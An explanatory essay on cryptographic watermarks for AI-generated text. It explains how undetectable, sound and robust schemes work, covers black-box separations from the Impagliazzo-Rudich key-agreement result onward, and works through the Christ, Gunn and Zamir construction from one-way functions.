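# What black-box separations say about provable watermarks for AI-generated text

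## Watermarks, their guarantees and two meanings of "black box"

A watermark for AI-generated text is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model's provider puts into its output, so that anyone with a secret key can later recognise the text. The detection tools that teachers use on essays instead look for differences in style between machine and human prose, and they come with no guarantee. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) cites news reports of students falsely accused because of such tools, and evidence that this happens more often to writers who are not native speakers of English. A provable watermark comes with theorems about how rarely it raises a false alarm, whether a reader without the key can notice it, and how much editing it survives. Those theorems nearly always depend on some cryptographic problem being hard, and since 2024 researchers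 have been working out which problems are sufficient.

### Steering a random draw

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the prompt and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (GPT-4's has 100,277). A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until it draws a special token that ends the response. Everything up to the draw is deterministic. Song and Shahabi (2025) point out in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* that watermarks exploit this split between deterministic probabilities and a random draw. The provider can leave the probabilities alone and change only the source of the randomness.

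The mechanism is easiest to see with a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1. Larger vocabularies reduce to this case, because tokens can be written in binary (about 17 bits each for GPT-4) and a sampler can draw the bits one after another. Suppose the model gives token 1 the probability p. An ordinary sampler picks a fresh number u, uniform between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if u ≤ p and 0 otherwise. In a warm-up scheme that Christ and colleagues describe, the provider picks a list u₁, u₂, u₃, … in advance and keeps it as the secret key. Each u is still uniform, so token 1 still comes up with probability exactly p. But the text is now correlated with the list, because the token is usually 1 where u is close to 0 and usually 0 where u is close to 1.

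To test for this lean, the detector scores each token ln(1/u) if it is a 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is a 0. Text written independently of the list averages 1 per token. Marked text averages 1 + ln 2 · H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the draw, the number of bits of choice the model had at that token. For a fair coin, H is 1 and the average rises to about 1.69. If one token has probability 0.99, H is about 0.08 and the average is only 1.06. Random fluctuations in the total grow with the square root of the length, so the test then needs roughly 150 times as much text as with a fair coin to reach the same confidence. If a reply has only one possible wording, H is 0 at every token and the reply can't be marked.

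The test uses neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities, which someone checking an essay would not have. Deployed systems such as Google's SynthID-Text also work by influencing the random choice of tokens.

### Distortion-free and undetectable

Christ and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as three algorithms. Setup makes a secret key, Wat takes a prompt and the key and returns marked text, and Detect takes a text and the key and returns true or false.

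The list scheme is distortion-free, a term that Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) use in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* to mean that a single response, averaged over the choice of key, has exactly the distribution of the original model. Many watermarks are not distortion-free. For example, the one that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 raises the probability of a subset of tokens chosen using the key, and Kuditipudi's team found the bias of such schemes plainly visible on prompts like "Give me a list of 20 movies."

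In a summary of the same work, Kuditipudi (2023) illustrates the idea with ten coin flips. The provider fixes ten random numbers as the key and reports heads wherever the number is at most 1/2. The flips look perfectly fair to anyone without the key, but the key's holder can recognise them because ten independent flips would match the key with probability only 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand.

Suppose a user asks for ten flips twice. The key has not changed, so the same ten flips come back both times. An unmarked model would repeat the sequence with probability 1 in 1,024. Each answer looks random on its own, but a user can expose the watermark with two requests, without the key or any mathematics. Varying the prompt does not fix this. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) observes that the token at each position leans towards a secret value that is the same in every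 response.

Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce this problem by starting each response at a random point in a long list of n numbers. By the birthday paradox, some starting point recurs after about √n responses. To keep T responses of m tokens each close to undistorted, n has to grow faster than mT². The detector has to search the whole list, so detection slows down as T grows. Christ and Gunn conclude more generally that if a scheme picks from a stock of stored seeds and has an efficient detector, some efficient observer can tell marked from unmarked output without the key. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) give the same two drawbacks, limited diversity and slow detection, as the motive for a new design. It has a practical version with far greater diversity and a separate theoretical version with a proof of undetectability.

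Undetectability is the guarantee that holds even under repeated queries. Its definition uses the terms "efficient" and "negligible", which both refer to a security parameter λ. Song and Shahabi describe λ as a scaling knob that makes keys longer and attacks harder when turned up. An algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in λ. A quantity is negligible if, for every polynomial f, it is smaller than 1/f(λ) once λ is large enough. For example, 2^(−λ) is negligible but 1/λ¹⁰⁰ is not, even though 1/λ¹⁰⁰ is smaller until λ reaches nearly a thousand. Because these definitions describe how quantities change as λ grows, a theorem that uses them does not by itself determine a safe key length.

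With those words in place, the definition of Christ and colleagues runs as follows. A distinguisher D, which may be any efficient algorithm, can send prompts of its choice to the original model and also to a second system, and can choose each prompt in the light of earlier answers. The second system is either the original model again or the watermarked one. The scheme is undetectable if D outputs 1 with almost the same probability in both cases:

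|Pr(D outputs 1 with Model, Model) − Pr(D outputs 1 with Model, Wat)| ≤ negl(λ)

where negl(λ) stands for some negligible quantity. One consequence, which Christ and Gunn emphasise, is that the watermark cannot lower any measure of quality that a computer can evaluate efficiently, since the measure would otherwise serve as a distinguisher. A distortion-free scheme gives exact equality for one response. An undetectable scheme gives up exactness and gains near-equality, as far as any efficient observer can tell, over as many responses as the observer has time to collect. Song and Shahabi argue that the single-response guarantee creates a false sense of security, because people talk to chatbots over many rounds. That seems right for a provider worried about quality across millions of conversations, and less pressing for one who only wants individual answers to read normally.

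### Sound and robust

A scheme is sound if, for every fixed text, Detect returns true with only negligible probability over the random choice of key. Because the text is fixed before the key is chosen, soundness protects an author whose words are independent of the key. Song and Shahabi consider this too narrow. They argue that chatbots are now so common that nobody can count on having had no contact with marked text, and that the guarantee doesn't cover a writer who has absorbed or quoted some of it.

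Robustness means that Detect still finds the mark after a stated kind and amount of change. An editor may substitute, delete or insert tokens. The changes may be random, or an adversary may choose where to make them after studying earlier marked responses, after querying the detector, or even with knowledge of the key. A constant noise rate means that a fixed fraction of symbols changes, such as one in ten, however long the text is, while a sub-constant rate is a fraction that shrinks towards zero as λ grows.

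No watermarking scheme is robust to everything, since a determined user can always write the text from scratch. Kuditipudi and colleagues sensibly aim to make removing the watermark take about as much effort as writing the text without the model.

### Resting security on an assumption

Christ and colleagues prove that a watermark can be undetectable only to observers with limited computing time. An observer with unlimited time can detect any sound scheme that marks a fair share of its responses. The observer collects a moderate number of responses from the original model and from the suspect system, then runs Detect on all of them under every possible key. If the suspect system carries a watermark, Detect will flag noticeably more of its responses than of the original model's under some key. With a key of K bits, this takes on the order of 2^K steps, which is infeasible in practice. The list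 scheme is an exception only because its key is as long as the text and is used once. Any scheme that stays undetectable over many queries must therefore rely on some computation being hard.

The mildest assumption of this kind is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate, because nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to recover the factors. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Most of cryptography would be impossible without one-way functions, so assuming only that they exist is about as safe as any assumption in the field.

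A pseudorandom function, or PRF, is a family of efficiently computable functions F_sk, one for each secret key sk. An efficient observer who can query the function at any inputs, but does not have sk, cannot tell F_sk from a function whose values are independent and random. PRFs exist if and only if one-way functions exist, because a PRF can be built from any one-way function and a one-way function from any PRF.

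A PRF removes the need to store the long list. The provider sets u_j = F_sk(j) and keeps only the λ bits of sk. A single response is still indistinguishable from the model's own to any efficient program, because a program D that could tell the difference could be used to break the PRF. The attack has access to an unknown function, either F_sk or a truly random one. It generates a response from the language model with that function's values as the u's, runs D on the response and outputs D's answer. The response is a genuine sample from the model if the function is random and watermarked text if it is F_sk, so the attack's advantage in distinguishing the PRF from a random function is exactly D's advantage in detecting the watermark.

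An argument of this form is a reduction, and it is what cryptographers mean by basing security on an assumption. The theorem is conditional: whoever can notice the mark can also break the PRF, and from there can invert the one-way function underneath it. (Many responses under one key need a further idea, since F_sk(1) is the same number every time.)

### Pseudorandom codes

A watermark that is both undetectable and robust must use randomness that looks fresh for every response, yet the detector must recognise it every time, even after the text is damaged. Christ and Gunn identified the object that does this and named it a pseudorandom code (PRC). An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. A PRC is an error-correcting code with a key, and its codewords look random to anyone without the key.

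The two demands are hard to meet together. The simplest error-correcting code repeats each bit, so that 010 becomes 000111000. The message can still be recovered if one bit is flipped, but anyone can see the pattern. Encryption can produce output that looks random, but in the standard constructions a few flipped bits ruin decryption. Wrapping the encrypted text in an ordinary error-correcting code restores the tolerance but generally makes the structure visible again.

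The version that matters most for the theory is the zero-bit, secret-key PRC. It carries no message beyond "the mark is here". Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025), in *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*, define it with a random key sk of λ bits and two efficient algorithms. Enc(sk) is randomised and outputs a codeword of n bits. Dec(sk, x) takes an n-bit string x and outputs either 1, for "codeword", or ⊥, for "no codeword". The noise, written N_ρ, acts on each bit independently and replaces it with a coin flip with probability 1 − ρ. Half of those replacements change nothing, so each bit flips with probability (1 − ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.8, for example, one bit in ten flips. A constant noise rate means that ρ stays at some fixed value below 1 as λ grows. The code must satisfy three conditions:

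- Completeness under noise: if c is an output of Enc(sk) and c̃ is the result of applying N_ρ to c, then Dec(sk, c̃) = 1 with probability at least 1 − negl(λ).
- Soundness: for every fixed n-bit string x, Dec(sk, x) = ⊥ with probability at least 1 − negl(λ) over the choice of sk.
- Pseudorandomness: for every efficient algorithm A and every number m polynomial in λ, |Pr(A(c₁, …, c_m) = 1) − Pr(A(x₁, …, x_m) = 1)| ≤ negl(λ), where the c's are codewords under one random key and the x's are uniformly random strings.

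Without soundness, an encoder that outputs random strings and a decoder that always answers 1 would satisfy the definition. The conditions parallel the guarantees for text, and a provider obtains a watermark by feeding the sampler codewords in place of random numbers.

This is close to the weakest definition of a PRC. Any code that carries longer messages yields a zero-bit one, public-key versions satisfy stronger definitions, and random flips are the weakest noise in the literature. Garg and colleagues chose this version because a proof that it cannot be built in a certain way also rules out building any stronger version that way.

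### Black-box constructions and reductions

The PRF argument above did not depend on how F_sk computes its values or how D computes its output. The watermark called F_sk as a subroutine, and the proof ran D as one too. Cryptographers call a construction and proof of this kind black-box.

A construction, usually written G^f, builds a new tool out of a tool f by querying f on inputs and reading the outputs. In *Notions of Black-Box Reductions, Revisited*, Baecher, Brzuska and Fischlin (2013) give the strict form of the accompanying proof, the fully black-box reduction. This is a single efficient algorithm S that turns every adversary A against G^f into an attack on f, using A and f only through queries. S has to work even when A is inefficient, because S uses only A's answers and is unaffected by how long A took to find them.

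Reingold, Trevisan and Vadhan (2004) note in *Notions of Reducibility between Cryptographic Primitives* that most known constructions from one-way functions treat the function f as a black box. One proof then covers every candidate for f, so if mathematicians break one function, engineers can swap in another and keep the theorem. Black-box constructions also tend to be faster. Some constructions do work with the code of f, for instance by having one party prove, gate by gate, that it evaluated f correctly, but this usually takes far more computation than evaluating f.

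Baecher and colleagues list one-way functions, pseudorandom generators, PRFs and digital signatures as tools that cryptographers can build from one another with black-box methods. Other pairs of tools have a black-box separation, which is a proof that no black-box construction of one from the other exists. Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved the first in 1989, for key agreement and one-way functions. A separation does not rule out a construction that uses the code of f or some special structure in it.

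### Black-box access to a language model

Writers on watermarking also use "black box" in an unrelated sense. In Bahri and Wieting's *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024), the black box is the language model. The watermarker has sampling access, which means it can request and read outputs but cannot see the next-token probabilities. A company that rents a model through an interface that returns only text is in this position.

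The scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir is black-box in the cryptographic sense, since it only queries its PRF, but not in its use of the language model, since it must compare each u with the model's own probability p. They contrast this with steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking material and where the encoder can typically only draw samples. Steganographic schemes with only this access mostly have to assume that the text has enough entropy, or else lose security when it has little. A watermarker who can read the probabilities can compute how much entropy has gone into the text so far and start marking only when there is enough.

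All four combinations are possible. A scheme might only sample from the model while relying on the algebra of one particular hard problem, or it might read every probability while using its cryptography as a closed subroutine. A black-box separation restricts only the use of the cryptographic tool, so whether it applies to a scheme does not depend on whether the scheme can read the model's probabilities or only sample from it.

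In early 2025, the open question about watermarks that are both undetectable and robust was cryptographic. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, describe pseudorandom codes (PRCs) as equivalent to watermarks with strong guarantees of robustness and quality, so a limit on the codes is also a limit on the watermarks. Garg and colleagues complained that every PRC then known either relied on ad hoc assumptions or could be broken by attacks running in quasipolynomial time, only slightly more than polynomial. Döttling, Müller and Rajasree (2025), in *Separating Pseudorandom Codes from Local Oracles*, noticed that all the constructions relied on the hardness of problems about codes, and asked how far that was inherent.

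Both teams studied whether a black-box construction can turn one-way functions, or stronger generic tools such as public-key encryption, into a zero-bit PRC that tolerates a constant noise rate. If it can, the security of robust and undetectable watermarks can rest on mainstream cryptography. Otherwise, each such watermark has to rely on a more specific hard problem or a non-black-box construction.

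## The 1989 separation of key agreement from one-way functions

Key agreement is the task of two people, by convention Alice and Bob, who share no secret and want to settle on one while an eavesdropper, Eve, reads every message between them. Ralph Merkle proposed the first publicly known method in 1974, for a course project at Berkeley, and the instructor rejected it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a protocol with a far larger safety margin in 1976, and the RSA cryptosystem followed soon after. Both rely on particular algebraic problems, which somebody might one day solve by exploiting the algebra. Cryptographers therefore tried to build key agreement from an arbitrary one-way function, without success. Impagliazzo and Rudich (1990), in *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations*, gave strong evidence that standard techniques could not do it. (The date 1989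 comes from the conference where they presented the full proof.)

### Merkle's puzzles

Merkle's idea needs no algebra. It works with a random oracle, an imaginary public function H that answers each new query with a fresh random value and gives the same answer if anyone repeats the query. Barak and Mahmoody (2008), in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*, describe how to run his 1978 version with such an oracle. Take a million puzzles:

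- For each puzzle i, Alice picks a random secret xᵢ and a random number k between 1 and a million. She queries H at (i, k) and splits the answer in two. She publishes the first half as a tag and uses the second half to mask xᵢ.
- Bob picks one puzzle j at random and queries H at (j, 1), (j, 2) and so on until the tag matches. He can then unmask xⱼ. He sends Alice a hash of it, so that she knows which secret he found.

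Alice and Bob each make at most about a million queries. Eve sees all the puzzles and the hash, but she doesn't know which puzzle Bob chose, so she has to solve puzzles until one yields a secret that matches the hash. That takes up to a trillion queries, and about a quarter of a trillion on average.

With a million puzzles and a billion queries per second, Bob needs at most a millisecond and Eve up to 17 minutes. With a billion puzzles, Bob needs at most a second and Eve up to 32 years. Merkle pointed out that the gap becomes more useful as computers get faster. But if the honest parties make n queries, Eve needs only about n². This is polynomial in n, so the scheme doesn't meet the usual definition of security, which requires that every polynomial-time eavesdropper fail. Could a cleverer protocol, perhaps with many rounds of messages, force Eve to make more than about n² queries?

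### A world with one-way functions and nothing else

Proving that one-way functions are too weak for key agreement faces a logical obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that both exist, and if they do, the statement "if one-way functions exist, then key agreement is possible" is true. Impagliazzo and Rudich therefore imagined a different world, in which everyone can query a random permutation, an oracle that randomly shuffles the n-bit strings. For this argument, it behaves like a random oracle.

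The permutation is one-way even against someone who can do unlimited computing between queries. After q queries, their chance of finding the input behind a random n-bit output is only about q/2ⁿ. For n = 128 and a trillion queries, that is about 3 in 10²⁷.

Eve has unlimited computing power in this world, but she can make only polynomially many queries. If her computing power were limited, Alice and Bob could ignore the oracle and run Diffie and Hellman's protocol, and the experiment would reveal nothing about one-way functions. (Impagliazzo and Rudich assumed P = NP instead, which makes all the searching that Eve needs fast.)

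An Eve with unlimited computing power can break any protocol that doesn't use the oracle. She picks at random from all the ways Alice could have behaved, given the conversation. From Bob's side, Alice's actual behaviour is also a random pick from those possibilities, so Eve gets Bob's key exactly as often as Alice does. Any secrecy Alice and Bob have from Eve must therefore come from the oracle.

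### How the eavesdropper wins

In Merkle's puzzles, the oracle gives Alice and Bob some advantage over Eve because they both query H at the same point (j, k), which Eve probably hasn't queried. Impagliazzo and Rudich call a query that both parties make an intersection query, and their Eve tries to learn all such queries.

They first put the protocol into a standard form with n rounds. In each round, one party makes a single query and then sends a message. Suppose Alice has just spoken. Eve now does the following:

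1. She imagines a complete run of Alice that fits the conversation so far and every oracle answer Eve already has. If the imagined Alice makes a query whose answer Eve doesn't know, Eve invents one.
2. She puts all the queries from the imagined run to the real oracle and records the true answers.
3. She repeats these two steps about (3n/δ) · ln(2n/δ) times, where δ is the chance of failure she will accept.

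After Bob's messages she does the same with imagined runs of Bob.

Eve's attack can fail if Bob's next query is one that Alice has already made and Eve has not. Assuming for now that Bob knows no more about Alice's past queries than Eve does, if he has a fair chance of hitting one of them, that query also has a fair chance of appearing in each imagined run. In Barak and Mahmoody's analysis, a query that appears in an imagined run with probability 1/(10n) will be missing from all of 1000n log n runs with probability of roughly n⁻¹⁰⁰. Eve may miss less likely queries, but over n rounds they add at most about 1/10 to her chance of failure.

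Impagliazzo and Rudich connect this with the key by having Alice and Bob each query the oracle at the key as their last step. The key is then an intersection query, so it appears on Eve's list. She can usually identify it as the final query in most of her imagined runs.

The assumption about Bob's knowledge is not quite true, and most of the proof is spent repairing it. In a small example from Barak and Mahmoody, Alice's key is either a string of zeros or a string of ones, and she sends Bob the oracle's answer at that string. Bob queries the string of ones. If his answer differs from Alice's message, he knows that the key is the string of zeros, although he and Alice have no query in common. Eve can learn this only by making a query that is not an intersection query. Impagliazzo and Rudich showed that such dependence can spoil at most n of Eve's imagined runs in each round, which leaves enough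 good ones.

Their attack makes about n³ log n queries for a protocol in standard form. Putting a protocol into that form can square n, so in general the attack makes about n⁶ log n queries. They left open whether Merkle's n² was the best possible.

Barak and Mahmoody proved that no protocol can improve on Merkle's quadratic gap by more than a constant factor. In their attack, Eve calculates how likely it is that Alice or Bob has made each possible query. She asks only the "heavy" ones, with probability above a threshold such as 1/(100n), instead of every query in an imagined run. Alice and Bob make at most 2n queries between them, which suggests a limit of 2n ÷ 1/(100n) = 200n² heavy queries. The full analysis is harder because the probabilities shift as Eve learns more. In the final theorem, Eve makes at most 400n²/δ² queries and finds Bob's key with a probability at most δ lower than Alice's.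 With n at a million and δ at 0.1, that bound is 4 × 10¹⁶, far above the trillion for Merkle's puzzles. Both numbers grow as n², but the attack has a much larger constant.

Many later separations have reused the search for intersection queries. It fails for pseudorandom codes because, as Garg and colleagues point out, the encoder and decoder can use their shared key to hide every query.

### From an attack to a limit on proofs

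Suppose there were a fully black-box construction of key agreement from one-way functions. It would have to work with any one-way function, including the random oracle. Eve can break the resulting protocol with polynomially many queries, though her computations may be enormous. The construction's reduction must be able to use her to invert the function, however much she computes. It runs her polynomially many times, so the total number of queries is still polynomial. But no one can invert a random oracle with so few queries, so the construction cannot exist.

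Impagliazzo and Rudich also described a single oracle with the same effect. Half of it is a random permutation, and the other half solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The second half makes Eve's computations efficient. Digital signatures, pseudorandom generators and secret-key encryption all exist in this world, since cryptographers can build them from a one-way permutation in ways that work with any oracle. Key agreement does not exist there, and neither does anything that would provide it. This rules out public-key encryption, because Alice could send Bob a public key and Bob could reply with an encrypted secret.

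How much this rules out depends on what counts as a black-box proof. *Notions of Reducibility between Cryptographic Primitives* sorts the possibilities by what the proof has to deliver, for a construction that uses a one-way function f:

| Kind of reduction | What the proof must deliver | Possible for key agreement from one-way functions? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully black-box | One efficient algorithm that turns any adversary, even an inefficient one, into an attack on f | No |
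| Relativizing | An implication that still holds when everyone has access to the same oracle, whatever it is | No |
| Semi-black-box | For each efficient adversary that can query f, some efficient attack on f | No |
| Mildly black-box | For each efficient adversary that cannot query f, some efficient attack on f | Not ruled out |

Impagliazzo and Rudich had ruled out semi-black-box reductions only under the assumption that P = NP, so finding such a reduction would also prove P ≠ NP. Reingold, Trevisan and Vadhan removed the assumption by embedding the PSPACE solver in a small part of f itself.

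Their result about the last row is stranger. If one-way functions imply key agreement, then a mildly black-box reduction exists, apart from a technicality about which key lengths are secure. The proof considers two cases. In the first, key agreement is possible, so the construction can ignore f and run a secure protocol. In the second, there are no efficiently computable one-way functions, so an f that is hard to invert must also be hard to compute. Alice can then send Bob two random strings x and r in the open, and they can use a single bit computed from f(x) and r as their key, because an adversary without access to f can't predict that bit.

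Reingold and his co-authors conclude that the obstacle is often that a proof treats the adversary as a black box, and that a proof which examines the adversary's code might overcome it. They are right logically, but neither case gives anyone a usable protocol, so the result is better read as a warning about definitions than as a way forward.

### What remains possible

The separation rules out one way of proving that one-way functions imply key agreement. It leaves open whether the implication holds, and it doesn't show that key agreement is impossible.

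The separation does not cover specific assumptions with extra structure. Diffie and Hellman's protocol works because Alice and Bob can apply their secret exponents in either order and get the same result, a property that a random permutation lacks. The separation also does not rule out Merkle's protocol, which gives Alice and Bob only a quadratic advantage over an eavesdropper.

A construction may also use the code of the one-way function. Impagliazzo and Rudich knew of one general example, an identification scheme by Feige, Fiat and Shamir. Each person picks a random x and publishes f(x) as an identity, then proves they know x without revealing it. The proof uses the circuit that computes f, and a random permutation has no such circuit.

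Quantum computers can query the oracle on many inputs in superposition. *Impossibility of Perfectly Complete Many-Round Key Agreement in the QROM* (Li, Li et al., 2026) extended the separation to parties who make such queries but send classical messages and always agree on the key. If the two make q quantum queries in total, an eavesdropper can recover the key with on the order of q⁵ classical queries. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the proof in a single conversation, and Li, Li and colleagues checked and simplified it. The question is still open for protocols in which the parties occasionally disagree. Parties who can send quantum messages can agree on a key without any hardness assumption.

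### A barrier that cryptographers passed

Identity-based encryption lets anyone encrypt a message to Bob using only his email address and one short set of public parameters for the whole system. A central authority gives Bob the matching secret key. Boneh, Papakonstantinou and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Basing Identity Based Encryption on Trapdoor Permutations* (2008) that no black-box construction can build identity-based encryption from trapdoor permutations, or even from a strong form of public-key encryption.

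In *How powerful are the DDH hard groups?* (2012), Papakonstantinou, Rackoff and Vahlis proved the separation that bears directly on Diffie and Hellman's assumption. The assumption concerns a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. In the paper's model, the elements have random labels, and an algorithm can combine them only by querying an oracle.

A simple scheme illustrates the weakness that the attack exploits. The authority holds two secret numbers, a and b, and gives each user a different combination of them as a key. A user with a + b and another with a + 2b can pool their keys, double the second and subtract the first to get a + 3b, which is a third user's key. The full attack is much more complicated, but it also works by finding linear relations among keys.

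Nico Döttling and Sanjam Garg nevertheless built identity-based encryption from the Diffie–Hellman assumption in 2017. They used garbled circuits, which are scrambled programs that a recipient can run on one input without learning how they work inside. Each ciphertext contains a chain of these circuits, and each circuit encrypts the inputs that the recipient needs for the next. The circuits carry out group operations, so the sender has to write those operations out gate by gate. The 2012 theorem doesn't apply because an oracle has no gates to write out.

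However, the scheme is much slower than identity-based encryption from other algebraic assumptions. The theorem still stands, and *Generic-Group Identity-Based Encryption* (Schul-Ganz and Segev, 2021) sharpened it. If a scheme uses the group only as an oracle and has n group elements in its public parameters, it can serve at most n identities, which is no better than publishing a separate key for each user.

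Garbled circuits need only one-way functions, so they were an obvious candidate for getting past the 1989 separation too. In *Limits on the Power of Garbling Techniques for Public-Key Encryption* (2018), Garg, Hajiabadi and colleagues studied garbled circuits whose gates include the one-way function. They concluded that the known non-black-box techniques of this sort are perhaps insufficient for public-key encryption. Garg and Döttling, who had both got past a barrier of this kind, later worked on the two 2025 separations for pseudorandom codes, one on each team.

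### Bounds on cost

Some recent work in this tradition is about how many calls a black-box construction needs when one is known to exist. One example is the PRF. The standard construction, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, starts from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long that still looks random. The PRF applies the generator to its key and uses the first bit of the input to choose the left or right half of the result. It then repeats this step with the chosen half and the next bit until it reaches the end of the input, so a 128-bit input takes 128 calls. A later refinement hashes the input first and needs only slightly more than log n calls, where n is the length of the seed.

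*Lower Bounds on Black-Box Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions* (Alon, Dinur and Venkitasubramaniam, 2026) largely settled the open question of whether a single call could be enough. It proves that in a fully black-box construction that decides on all its calls in advance, the number of calls must grow at least about as fast as n/log n, or as m/log m for inputs of m bits if that is smaller. The proof covers reductions that run the adversary a number of times that doesn't depend on how many queries the adversary makes. As far as Alon and colleagues know, that includes every reduction in the literature. The bound doesn't apply to the standard construction, because each of its calls depends on the answer to the previous one.

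## An undetectable watermark from one-way functions alone

Christ and colleagues showed that a pseudorandom function, and therefore any one-way function, is enough to watermark text undetectably, no matter how many responses a user collects. The provider and the detector share a secret key from the start, so the 1989 separation, which concerns agreeing on a key in public, does not apply.

The simple PRF scheme fails over many responses because it uses the same numbers F_sk(1), F_sk(2) and so on for each one. If each response had its own label r, the provider could use F_sk(r, 1), F_sk(r, 2) and so on, which would give new numbers every time. But the detector needs r too. If r is a counter, the detector has to try every value the counter has ever had, which could mean billions for a popular chatbot. If r is a random string, the provider has to put it somewhere in the text, and a visible label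 would reveal the watermark. Christ and colleagues instead use the opening of the response as the label.

### The opening words as a seed

The scheme treats text as a string of bits. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11, with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The first bit is 0 with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the first bit is 0, the second is 0 with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The sampler can compute the probability of every bit this way, and drawing the bits one at a time gives each token its original probability.

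The sampler also keeps a running total of the empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the text it actually produced. A fair coin flip adds 1 bit to the total, and an outcome with probability 0.99 adds only about 0.01. To write a response, the sampler does the following:

1. It draws each bit in the ordinary way and updates the total.
2. When the total reaches λ, it stores all the bits so far as the seed r.
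3. At each later position i, it computes F_sk(r, i), read as a number between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if this number is at most the model's probability of a 1, and 0 otherwise.

If the response ends before its total entropy reaches λ, it carries no watermark. At 1.7 bits of entropy per token, a seed with λ = 128 takes about 75 tokens, or a short paragraph.

### Why nobody notices

Suppose first that a truly random function O replaces the PRF. An observer has already collected some responses and now sends another prompt. The watermarked model draws the seed exactly as the original model would. If the new seed differs from all the earlier ones, the sampler queries O only at new points. The values there are independent and uniform, so each later bit has exactly the same probability as in the original model. The observer can therefore tell the two models apart only if a seed repeats.

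A seed has an empirical entropy of at least λ, so the model had a probability of at most 2^(−λ) of producing it. The chance that the seed of the t-th response matches any earlier one is therefore at most (t − 1) · 2^(−λ). With λ = 128, the chance that any seed repeats among a trillion responses is below one in 600 trillion.

An observer can't easily force a repetition by pasting in an old response and asking the model to repeat it. The model gives each copied word a probability near 1, so these words add almost nothing to the total, and the seed doesn't end until the response reaches less predictable text.

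The last step puts the PRF back. The same reduction as for a single response shows that no efficient observer can notice this change. The proof requires no assumptions about the model or the prompts.

### Finding the mark

The detector doesn't know where the seed ends, so it tries every possibility. For each i, it takes the first i bits as r, computes F_sk(r, j) for every later position j, and adds up the same scores as in the list scheme. Four marked bits might look like this:

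| Model's probability of a 1 | F_sk(r, j) | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1 | ln(1/0.31) = 1.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1 | ln(1/0.72) = 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0 | ln(1/0.36) = 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0 | ln(1/0.12) = 2.12 |

The total is 4.64, compared with an average of 4 for text unrelated to the key, but four bits are too few to establish a watermark. The detector reports one only if, for some i, the total over the remaining n bits exceeds n + λ√n. Each score of unrelated text has a mean and a standard deviation of 1, so this threshold is λ standard deviations above the total's mean. Christ and colleagues prove that unrelated text exceeds it with probability at most (4/5)^λ for any one i. Trying every i in a text of L bits multiplies this bound by at most L, so the chance of a false alarm remains negligible.

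In marked text, at the correct i, an output of 1 means that F_sk(r, j) was at most p, the model's probability of a 1. The bit's score is then distributed like ln(1/p) plus the score of an unrelated bit. The same holds for an output of 0, with the probability of a 0 in place of p. The total score of the marked part therefore exceeds that of unrelated text by ln 2 times the empirical entropy.

With λ = 16 and 10,000 bits after the seed (about 590 tokens), unrelated text scores about 10,000 and the threshold is 11,600. If every bit were a fair coin flip, marked text would average about 16,900 and the detector would easily find it. At 1.7 bits of entropy per token, or 0.1 per binary digit, marked text averages only about 10,700. At that entropy, the average reaches the threshold after about 3,100 tokens, or after about 200,000 tokens (the length of a long novel) if λ = 128.

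Those lengths are longer than they need to be, because λ sets both the entropy of the seed and the threshold. An engineer could keep a 128-bit seed and set the threshold at ten standard deviations, accepting more false alarms. The average score would then cross the threshold after about 1,200 tokens.

### Why the text must have enough entropy

The theorem guarantees detection, except with negligible probability, if a response of L bits has an empirical entropy of at least (4/ln 2) · λ√L, or about 5.8λ√L. The marked part has to gain λ√L to reach the threshold and another λ√L as a margin against random variation, and the seed also uses up some entropy. The entropy of ordinary prose grows roughly in proportion to its length, while the requirement grows only with the square root, so a sufficiently long passage meets it.

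Every undetectable and sound scheme needs some condition of this kind. Suppose the model gives a certain answer one time in a thousand. Soundness requires the detector to reject that fixed text under almost every key, so a provider that marked every answer would have to stop the model from giving this one. A user who asked the same question 100,000 times would then never see an answer that should appear about 100 times. More generally, Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme marks responses whose empirical entropy is t or less, an observer can detect the watermarking with a number of queries exponential in t.

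The condition refers to the response that the model actually gave, rather than to the model's average entropy, which can be high even when most replies can't be marked. For example, a model that returns an empty reply 99 times in 100 and otherwise a string of 100,000 coin flips has an average entropy of over 1,000 bits, but a provider can mark at most about one reply in 100.

It is an open question whether the entropy requirement has to grow with L. Christ and colleagues also describe a simpler scheme that needs only 6λ bits of entropy at any length. It resamples the whole response until a PRF of the text outputs b zeros. This takes about 2^b draws per response and gives one false alarm in 2^b texts, so the provider can't make false alarms negligible without making generation infeasibly slow.

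### One changed token

The detector needs the exact seed. If an editor changes one bit of it, the PRF returns unrelated numbers at every later position, so the rest of the response scores like unmarked text. Changing a bit after the seed affects only that bit's score, but inserting or deleting one shifts every later bit to a new position.

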